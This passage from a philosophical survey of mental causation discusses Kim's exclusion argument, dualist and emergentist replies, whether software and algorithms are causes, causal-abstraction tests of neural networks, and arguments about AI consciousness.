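Kim thought that beliefs and desires could keep their causal powers through functional reduction. In *Emergence* he denied that this works for felt qualities, because he thought no causal role defines them. His own argument then implies that the way thirst feels has no effects. Kim accepted this in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), but thought the loss was small. A driver has to be able to tell red lights from green ones, and that ability has a causal role. The driver can do this however red looks, as long as it looks different from green.

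The general positions therefore divide in a new way once beliefs and feelings come apart:

| Position | Does her belief that the glass holds water help move her arm? | Does the way her thirst feels? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's reductive view | Yes, as a neural state | No |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Yes, along with its realizer | Yes, if feelings have physical realizers too |
| Strong emergentism | Yes, perhaps through ordinary physical powers | Yes, through a power that physics lacks |
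| Epiphenomenalism about the whole mind | No | No |

If feelings are epiphenomenal, we lose more than Kim's traffic-light example suggests. The woman's feeling of thirst doesn't help cause the throat movements that produce the words "I'm parched". It would also follow that nobody has ever winced, taken a painkiller or written a poem because of how pain feels. Bodies without minds would function in exactly the same way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and would even make the same complaints about epiphenomenalism. William James added an evolutionary worry: if feelings do nothing, natural selection can't explain why drinking when thirsty feels pleasant and burning a hand feels awful, since the reverse would have served survival equally well.

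David Chalmers took the first of these problems seriously in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), calling it the paradox of phenomenal judgement. He considered a zombie, a creature physically identical to a person but with no experience, which would say "I am conscious" for the same physical reasons as the person does. This raises the question of how the person knows she isn't a zombie. Chalmers answered that knowledge of one's present experience, unlike knowledge of a tree, doesn't rest on a causal link. In his view, she is directly acquainted with the feeling, and the feeling itself is part of her thought about it. The zombie has no feeling to be acquainted with, so its thought is different and unjustified, even though it says the same words.

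This is a serious answer to the question of how she knows. It works less well for yesterday's thirst, because she can no longer be acquainted with that feeling and remembers it through traces left by its neural basis alone. It also doesn't make the feeling a cause of her words. Chalmers regarded that result as strange but not incoherent, and he has never been committed to it. He has also explored the idea that experience is the inner nature of whatever physics describes from the outside. If that were so, experience would take part in physical causation.

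Many physicalists think that Kim went wrong earlier, by demanding a definition. On their view, the feeling of thirst is a neural state, and the gap is between two ways of thinking about that state. Water is H₂O, even though analysing the word "water" does not reveal this. Since the neural state causes her to say that she is parched, so does the feeling. Kim would object that this does not explain why that state feels like thirst and not like an itch, which was the British emergentists' question. These physicalists usually reply that identities need evidence but no explanation. Others, such as Daniel Dennett, deny that there is any felt quality over and above the causal role, and so have to explain why almost everyone thinks there is.

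Strong emergentists say that the feeling moves the arm by a power of its own. Only this answer implies that particles move differently than they would under microphysical laws alone, so only it conflicts with the evidence for causal closure.

### Dualists who keep feelings at work

Two recent accounts try to give non-physical feelings a causal role without any detectable breach in physics. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, relies on the principle that a later event's dependence on an earlier one is enough for causation. Let F be the woman's feeling of thirst, and let B say that her brain is in one of the states that, by a law of nature, bring F with them. The argument is

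$$\neg B\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\neg F,\qquad \neg F\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\neg B,\qquad \neg B\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\neg R$$

$$\text{therefore}\qquad \neg F\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\neg R$$

Conditionals of this kind can't always be chained together, but here the first two together imply that the nearest situations without the feeling are the nearest situations without its neural basis, so whatever is true of one set is true of the other.

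The middle conditional is where dualists get into trouble, because for them there are two ways to take the feeling away:

| What changes | Law that breaks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Her brain is in none of the states that go with the feeling | A law of physics, slightly | Her arm stays still, and the physical future differs from ours |
| Only the feeling goes | The law linking brain and feeling | Her arm moves, and the physical future matches ours exactly |

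On Lewis's standard ranking, the situation in the bottom row is closer to the actual one because it matches much more of history. She would then have reached without the feeling, so the feeling made no difference. Kroedel points out that dualists may rank the laws differently. If the laws linking brains and feelings are "more necessary" than the laws of physics, breaking one of them always takes us further from the actual situation than breaking a law of physics does, so the top row is closer. He calls this view super-nomological dualism.

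A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether there is any reason to believe this, apart from its giving dualists the causes they want, and notes that Kroedel doesn't defend the view himself. Another problem is that the principle counts doubtful things as causes. If someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and is electrocuted, the ladder's opacity counts as a cause of the death, because nobody makes ladders from transparent conductors, and so a ladder that wasn't opaque probably wouldn't have conducted. Kroedel accepts this and says that such causes explain very little. But the feeling of thirst is awkwardly similar, since her reaching depends on it because taking it away means taking away the neurons.

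In a later chapter of the same book, *The Exclusion Problem*, Kroedel also disputes Bennett's view that dualists must accept overdetermination. He agrees with her that N1 without the feeling would still have moved the arm, but disputes that the feeling without N1 would have done so too. Had the woman felt thirsty without N1, her brain would have needed some other basis for the feeling, and installing one might have damaged the connections to her arm, so she might not have reached. This argument works only if the alternatives to N1 are remote possibilities. If N2 could easily have taken its place, she would have reached either way, and the case again resembles the firing squad. Kroedel also argues that even if such cases do involve overdetermination, they are too unlike firing squads for it to be objectionable.

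Saad (2025), in *A dualist theory of experience*, wants feelings to do the causing themselves. He begins by weakening closure to the claim that no possible experiment in physics or neuroscience would reveal a violation of it. That allows him to separate two things that usually go together. N1 may guarantee, by law, that the arm will move, and still not be what moves it. Two further laws then settle which feelings there are and what they do:

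- **Subset Law\*.** A physical state has default powers, the ones it would have if no experience interfered. If the powers of some kind of feeling are all among a state's default powers, whoever is in that state has that feeling.
- **Delegatory Law.** The feeling then exercises those powers in place of the physical state.

Saad compares N1 to a sergeant who orders the troops to advance at the same moment as a major. The sergeant's order would have been enough, but the troops advance because of the major's. Without the Delegatory Law, the feeling and the neural state would each move the arm, which is ordinary overdetermination. Wilson's physicalist can say that thirst and N1 share one power, but a dualist has two separate things with matching powers, like Bennett's two matching rocks.

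The theory has one clear advantage over epiphenomenalism, which is that it explains why a state that makes people drink comes with a feeling suited to making people drink. This answers James. The theory also implies that an exact functional copy of a person, in whatever material, would have the same experiences. But Saad has to suppose that kinds of feeling have their causal powers before anyone has felt them, and that there are enough unfelt kinds that it is unsurprising for some to match a brain.

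The main difficulty is that delegation makes no observable difference. One set of laws governs the movements of unconscious matter and another governs those of conscious bodies, and the two happen to yield the same movements in every case. Saad replies that he didn't add this match to hide the violations; it follows from Subset Law\*, which he needs anyway to specify which feelings occur. He also grants that no test could distinguish his theory from the version without delegation, but adds that physicalism and epiphenomenalism are no better off. That is a fair defence against the charge of untestability, but it leaves the choice to parsimony, which does not favour a theory in which physical states are always sufficient for the movements of conscious bodies but never produce them. Moreover, on Lewis's ranking, N1 would have moved the arm if the feeling had been missing, so in Saad's theory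 the movement doesn't depend on the feeling that produces it. Kroedel's argument does secure this dependence, but it doesn't address whether the feeling produces the movement.

### A brain that sets its own equations

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, try to find room for mental causes without dualism or any new force. Their dual-laws model describes a system that works in five steps:

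1. Several neural networks each compute a function, such as X or Y. A function can't change unless its neurons or synapses do.
2. A separate code selects some of these functions and puts them in order, which defines an equation such as XY = YX.
3. The difference between the two sides of the equation is an error signal.
4. Feedback adjusts the neurons and synapses until the error disappears.
5. A slower process, with its own rules, rewrites the code and so sets a new equation.

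Suppose network X doubles a number and network Y adds 1, and the code requires that their order not matter. Starting from 3, adding and then doubling gives 8, while doubling and then adding gives 7, so the error is 1. Feedback could remove the error by weakening Y until it adds nothing. If the code then changes to require X = Y, the same networks give 6 and 3, and the synapses must change again. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi count the change of equation as a higher-level cause and the change in the synapses as its effect. They call this whole-to-parts causation because the equation is about whole networks and the feedback alters the cells in them. They think consciousness requires it, and that conscious states in turn act on the brain by altering what the code selects, much as attention does. They do not address what experience feels like.

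They also say that Kim's argument doesn't apply to their model. *Mental causation in a physical world* (2023), a forerunner of that model, concedes that the argument seems correct for systems without such feedback. According to *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (2026), Kim never considered a higher level made up of many elements. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) argues that the code doesn't supervene on the neurons and synapses it controls, so one can intervene on it without changing them. This would answer Baumgartner's objection that nobody can change a higher-level state separately from its basis.

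Kim's argument still applies to this model. His six steps include no assumption about how many higher-level states there are. The code is independent of the networks it controls, but not of the brain, because some circuit has to store it, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi themselves say that the physical states representing the code help determine how it changes. If that circuit takes the place of N1, the argument works as before. A test for epiphenomena in the formal paper gives the same result. Ohmura and colleagues show that a higher-level state is epiphenomenal if one can calculate it from the physical state at each moment and then rewrite the dynamics without it. One can do this with the code if the physical state includes the storage circuit.

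Ohmura and Kuniyoshi half acknowledge the point. They use a special symbol to mark one quantity as the cause of another, and they note that replacing it with an ordinary equals sign turns the model into a deterministic system with a single level. Their case rests mainly on the claim, familiar from *Causal Stance*, that closure is not a thesis of physics. But by the manipulation standard they adopt, a neuroscientist who could change what a person does by rewiring the storage circuit would have found a physical cause. The model may still be a good account of how a brain could set goals for itself and pursue them. To show that the code is a cause as well as the circuit, the model's defenders would have to argue that the two are identical or share their causal powers, or show that the same code in a different circuit would have had the same effect.

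## Computation: whether software and algorithms have causal powers

The same sorting program can run on a phone and on an old desktop computer, although their chips have little in common. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that minds are like programs in this respect. He compared mental states such as thirst to the states of a program, so two creatures can both be thirsty without being physically alike. The analogy also seems to help explain how mental states can be causes, because few people find it mysterious that a program can land an aircraft.

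### Software and the flow of electrons

The physicists George Ellis and Barbara Drossel think that computers are a clear case of downward causation. Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, use a simple sorting method called Bubblesort, which compares neighbouring items and swaps any pair in the wrong order. Given the list 3, 1, 2, it works like this:

1. Compare 3 with 1. The larger comes first, so swap them: 1, 3, 2.
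2. Compare 3 with 2 and swap them: 1, 2, 3.
3. Start again and compare 1 with 2. They are in order, so stop.

Inside the chip, each of these "if" decisions becomes a voltage on the control terminal of a transistor. Current flows only when the voltage is above a certain threshold, where it draws electrons into a channel. Loading a different program into the same hardware changes which currents flow. Ellis and Drossel treat causation as dependence, so they conclude that the program causes the currents.

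They also draw a much stronger conclusion, that physics is not causally complete. One reason is that a chip's present state does not determine its later states, since new data keep arriving from keyboards, aircraft sensors or radioactive decay detectors. Another is that nobody has derived a transistor's behaviour from the basic equation for its electrons and nuclei without adding approximations. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), by Ellis, likewise argues that closure holds only for several levels taken together.

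Neither reason counts against closure, which is a claim about physics as a whole, not a single chip. The voltage on one transistor comes from charges elsewhere in the machine, and the data arrive through physical events such as key presses or radio waves. The probabilistic version of closure allows for chance events such as radioactive decay. The missing derivation is the same kind of gap that Hendry found in chemistry, and it doesn't show that any electron moves differently from how the local fields push it. Ellis and Drossel accept, in reply to a referee, that physical processes accompany every input.

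So the program may be a cause, but it has no causal powers beyond those of its physical states. The exclusion argument applies to it as it does to thirst. Let S be the state of having found that the first number is larger, and let V1 be the pattern of voltages that realizes S in this chip. V1 is sufficient for the swap. S is not identical to V1, because another chip would realize S differently. If the swap has only one sufficient cause, S did not cause it.

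Ellis and Drossel answer that this leaves out how V1 came to be there. Somebody wrote the program and another program translated it into machine code, and no law of physics produces Bubblesort by itself. This history helps explain why the chip contains that pattern, much as Dretske's electrician helps explain why a thermostat turns on the heating. But typing and translating are also physical processes, so the exclusion argument applies to them too.

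The replies that non-reductive physicalists gave for thirst work better. S has only some of V1's powers, since V1 can also affect a probe that touches one particular wire. S also makes the difference to the swap, because the swap would have followed in any chip that ran the program correctly. This is even clearer than it is for thirst, because engineers deliberately make the realizers interchangeable. Java programs, for example, run on a "virtual machine", a layer of software that lets the same program work on many kinds of hardware.

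Even so, Ellis and Drossel's claim that the algorithm itself, an abstract thing, has causal powers remains doubtful. Someone who edits a sorting program changes what a machine stores, not Bubblesort itself, which, like the number three, has no location or date. Ellis and Drossel discuss an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which a grandmother cannot share 20 sweets equally among three grandchildren. Arithmetic explains why she fails, but it doesn't cause her to fail. Similarly, the mathematical fact that repeatedly swapping out-of-order neighbours eventually sorts any list explains why the machine's output is always sorted. The machine's running of the program, unlike the algorithm, happens at a particular time and so could be a cause.

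### Sleeping pills and bullfights

Ned Block raised a different doubt in *Can the Mind Change the World?* (1990). In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". To be dormitive is to have some property that causes sleep. A chemical property of the opium causes the sleep, and being dormitive seems to add only the fact that some property does so.

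Block argued that a property defined by certain effects doesn't cause those effects, though it can cause others. Suppose that a bullfighter's cape is "provocative" if it has some property that angers bulls. The bull reacts to the way the cape looks or moves, not to its being provocative. But members of an animal-welfare society might be angry because the cape is provocative, since they understand that it angers bulls.

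Computational states seem to be defined partly by their effects, because a program specifies each state by what leads to it and what it leads to. For example, S might be defined as whatever state results from finding the larger number first and leads to a swap. "The machine swapped the numbers because it was in S" then sounds like Molière's doctor explaining that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The same objection applies to thirst if thirst is by definition a state that causes drinking. The objection doesn't depend on causal closure.

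The objection that a program's states are linked to their effects by definition is weaker for later effects. The definition of state S mentions the next step, but not the sorted list on the screen or the clerk who finds a name in it. Programmers often discover that code they wrote to sort a list does not sort it, so the link between a program's states and its eventual output does not hold by definition.

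Much also depends on what kind of property S is. If S is the property of *having some property* that leads to a swap, Block seems to be right about the swap. On Wilson's subset account, S instead has its own small set of powers, including the power to cause the swap. The difference-making test can't be used to decide between these readings. Dormitive pills put people to sleep and others don't, so being dormitive passes both of List and Menzies's conditions, even though it doesn't seem to be what causes the sleep.

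### One gate, two functions

A further difficulty concerns what a machine is computing in the first place. Suppose a logic gate, a small circuit with two inputs, has a high output voltage only when both input voltages are high. Engineers usually let a high voltage stand for 1 and a low voltage for 0, but they could do the reverse:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
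|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate's physical behaviour is the same under both labellings, but it computes AND under the first, where the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR under the second, where the output is 1 if at least one input is 1.

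The same is true of a whole computer. With two-digit binary numbers, swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1, 0. A machine that sorts lists into ascending order under one labelling therefore sorts them into descending order under the other. If the direction of sorting depends only on how people read the voltages, it cannot affect any electron.

One response is to identify the computation with what the two labellings have in common. The gate responds differently when both inputs are high than it does to any other combination, and that pattern does have effects. Another response is that the gate's use determines the labels. If the gate is in a car and high voltages mean closed doors, then a high output means that both doors are closed. But the computation then depends partly on things outside the gate, which raises the same doubt about the computation's effects as it did about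 those of the woman's desire for water.

### Does a rock run every program?

By 1988 Putnam had turned against his own analogy. He argued that almost any physical object runs any program of a simple kind, if running a program only means passing through states that correspond to the program's. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. Over four seconds a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we let "A" stand for r1 or r3 and "B" for r2 or r4, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly argued that a big enough wall contains some pattern of moving molecules that matches WordStar, a word processor of the time.

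If this were right, running Bubblesort could not explain why a computer sorts lists, since the table under the computer would be running it too.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would happen in situations that never arise, and that an object running the program must meet those specifications too. The computer sorted 3, 1, 2, but it would also have sorted 2, 3, 1. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers found that this requirement wasn't strong enough for the simplest programs, which take no input. An object with a reliable clock and a dial has enough dependable states for someone to match them to any such program. He therefore added that the parts of a computational state must correspond to separate parts of the object, and that these must affect one another as the program specifies. In a real sorting machine, the three numbers are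 in three places in memory, and changing one changes the result accordingly.

### Swapping states in neural networks

Researchers now apply this kind of test to artificial neural networks. Training sets the strengths of a network's connections, so nobody writes its algorithm and researchers have to discover it afterwards, but they can record and change the activity of every unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops Chalmers's idea for these networks.

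Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. A network sees two pairs of shapes and must say whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that both contain matching shapes or neither does. A natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the two results. To test whether a network uses it, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an internal state from one run into the other:

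| Run | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: circle, circle, star, star | match | match | yes |
| Donor: circle, square, star, moon | no match | no match | yes |
| Original, with the donor's state for the first pair | no match (copied) | match | the algorithm predicts no |

Both inputs lead to "yes" by themselves, so copying the donor's answer wouldn't produce the predicted "no". If the network does answer "no", and continues to match the algorithm over many such swaps, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i a change to the network. With τ translating the network's states into the algorithm's and ω(i) for the corresponding change to the algorithm, the condition is

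$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Changing the network and then describing the result in the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Carroll and Parola's condition for a useful higher-level description is similar, as is computational closure, but neither involves interventions.

Geiger and colleagues first build a small network by hand, in which two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two units are equal only when the first two inputs match, so together they record whether those inputs match. Trained networks are less tidy, and in an earlier experiment Geiger and others could find no separate group of units that recorded this. They found the algorithm only after "rotating" the network's activity, which means looking at weighted combinations of units instead of individual ones.

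When a network passes this test, the state that records the first pair is a cause on Woodward's account, because intervening on it changes the answer. It is a higher-level cause in the same sense that thirst is. But the result depends on which translations researchers are allowed to use.

### When every algorithm fits

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a translation that seems to go too far. In their circuit, one component records whether the first pair matches, but its output affects nothing. Another component works out the final answer from all four shapes at once. No component records whether the second pair matches, but if we define "the second pair matches" as "the two components agree", the original algorithm fits perfectly. To change only the result for the first pair, we have to alter the second component as well. Under this translation, a component with no effects corresponds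 to a cause of the answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If there is no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, though the list may be endless.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so no information is lost.
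- Some pattern of activity in each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Since every layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough translation can recover any variable from it. Every layer can also lead to any output, so the translation can always map to a pattern of activity that gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

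They then tested how easily a computer could learn such translations. They compared simple translations, which used single units or weighted combinations of them, with flexible ones that were themselves neural networks. One test used the task with pairs and a three-layer network. The other used Pythia, a family of language models with 31 million to 410 million adjustable connection strengths. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records the order of the names and selects the right one.

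| Network | Can it do the task? | Swaps that match the algorithm, with a flexible translation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network after training | yes, over 99% correct | nearly all, at every layer |
| Three-layer network before training | no | over 80% |
| Language models before training | no | 100% |

An untrained network has random connections, so it cannot be using the algorithm. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But with weighted combinations of units, the match for the largest language model improved roughly as the model learned the task.

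The most likely explanation is that the flexible translation learned the task itself, by learning how to put a random network into states that produce the required answers. Someone can then change the network's answer by changing "whether the names are in this order", even though the network doesn't use that information when left alone. Such control is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the information being changed.

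When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on some names and tested it on others, it failed. This suggests that real algorithms can be separated from imposed ones by testing whether they predict what the network will do with new inputs, as Geiger and colleagues also propose. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some translation fits, but add that many such claims explain very little. A good explanation should extend to new cases. If a child really compares pairs, for example, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. This seems right as a test of explanations, but it is less satisfying as an account of causal powers, because what a network does now should not depend on how well people can predict it later. It would be better to require that the algorithm's variables correspond to differences that the network's own later layers respond to, though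 nobody has a precise and general rule for this.

### A simulated brain

The question of what belongs to a machine itself matters most for consciousness. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a system's power to affect itself as a whole. Two switches that each take on the other's last setting form a whole in this sense, because cutting the connection between them would destroy the way the pair works. If each switch kept its own setting instead, the cut would change nothing, and the switches would be two separate things. The theory measures this unity with a quantity called Φ, and attributes consciousness only to the set of parts with the highest Φ, not to any set that overlaps it. Like effective information, Φ depends on what a system would do from many possible states.

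Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to pairs of simple systems made of on–off units, where one system is a basic computer that perfectly simulates the other. The theory implies that the two systems do not have the same experience even though they do the same thing, regardless of what the simulated system does. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a conventional computer would probably break up into many small parts, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Christof Koch note in *Consciousness* that, similarly, a computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time around it.

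According to the theory, an artificial brain could be as conscious as a person if its silicon parts affected one another as neurons do. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* gives, as support for functionalism, a thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons one by one with chips. This is no objection to the theory, because each chip would take over a neuron's connections and so preserve the physical structure. The dispute is about an ordinary computer in which one processor updates every simulated neuron in turn.

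Functionalists can reply that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a computer that simulates another computer sorting a list does sort the list. Comparing consciousness with gravity assumes that consciousness is more like wetness than sorting, which is the point in dispute. Kanai and Ma (2026) develop this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They accept that matching inputs and outputs is not enough, since a huge table of ready-made answers could do that. They also exclude states that exist only in an observer's labels. But if consciousness depends on a certain causal organization, a machine that has that organization through its own workings has whatever consciousness depends on, even if people call it a simulation.

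If an engineer changes the stored value for one simulated neuron, the values for the neurons connected to it will change at later steps, just as the activity of connected neurons would in a brain. This is a causal structure, and finding it doesn't require a contrived mapping between program and hardware, because each simulated neuron has its own place in memory. Functionalists think this could be enough for a mind. Defenders of integrated information theory object that the influence always passes through the same shared processor, so the computer's physical parts lack the brain's causal structure.

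Findlay and colleagues have shown what follows from the theory, but functionalists have no reason to accept its starting point. Kanai and Ma's conclusion is conditional too, and they don't claim that any existing computer has the right organization. Behaviour can't show who is right, since the two systems behave identically. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that this makes integrated information theory untestable, because one can replace a network that has feedback with a larger one that has none and gives the same outputs. According to the theory, the second network isn't conscious, although it would give the same reports.

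### Exclusion arguments about artificial intelligence

Two recent arguments against AI consciousness rely on mental causation. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, conclude that it is permissible to unplug an AI that begs people not to. They rely partly on Kim's argument that mental states have no effects unless they are identical to physical states, from which they infer that a mind cannot be a pattern that moves freely from one material to another.

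Kim's argument doesn't support a distinction between brains and chips. It implies that if an AI has beliefs, each belief is a physical state of its hardware, just as each of the woman's beliefs is a state of her neurons. Functional reduction explicitly allows different states to fill the same role in different systems. And if the exclusion argument showed that software never causes anything, it would also show that human decisions never do. Bekkers and Ciaunica rule out conscious AI for a different reason. They hold that a conscious subject must be a living system that continually produces its own parts. They defend this requirement as part of a view on which experience is more fundamental than matter, so someone who rejects that view will need a separate reason to accept the requirement.

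Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, start from the idea that consciousness makes a difference to how a system's physical states change over time. Their argument has three premises:

1. Engineers design and check chips so that nothing changes the computation from what the specification says.
2. If consciousness makes a difference and an AI system is conscious, then something does change the system's computation.
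3. AI systems run on such chips.

So if consciousness makes a difference, AI systems are not conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig think it must make a difference, because otherwise researchers could learn nothing about experiences from people's reports of them.

A functionalist should reject the second premise. A chip that runs Bubblesort passes through different states from one that doesn't, so running Bubblesort makes a difference to the chip. Yet every transistor still meets its specification, and checking the chip doesn't prevent it from sorting. If consciousness consists in running a certain kind of program, it could make a difference in the same way. Kleiner and Ludwig's argument is much stronger against the view that feelings move matter by a power not found in physics. Such a power would have to make the chip behave differently from how its designers expect, and designers work hard to remove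 any such differences that would affect the computation.

The main positions therefore have different consequences for machines:

| If this is true | This follows | This does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's reductive view | Each run of a program is a physical event in a chip, with that event's powers | Only brains can have beliefs |
| Non-reductive physicalism | A program state and its voltages can both cause the output | A machine that runs the right program is conscious |
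| Feelings have a power that physics lacks | A chip that never departs from its specification has no feelings that affect its computation | No machine of any design could have feelings |
| Feelings have no effects | An AI's feelings, if it had any, would not cause its pleas | It has no feelings |
| Integrated information theory | A conventional computer does not become conscious by simulating a brain | No artificial system could be conscious |
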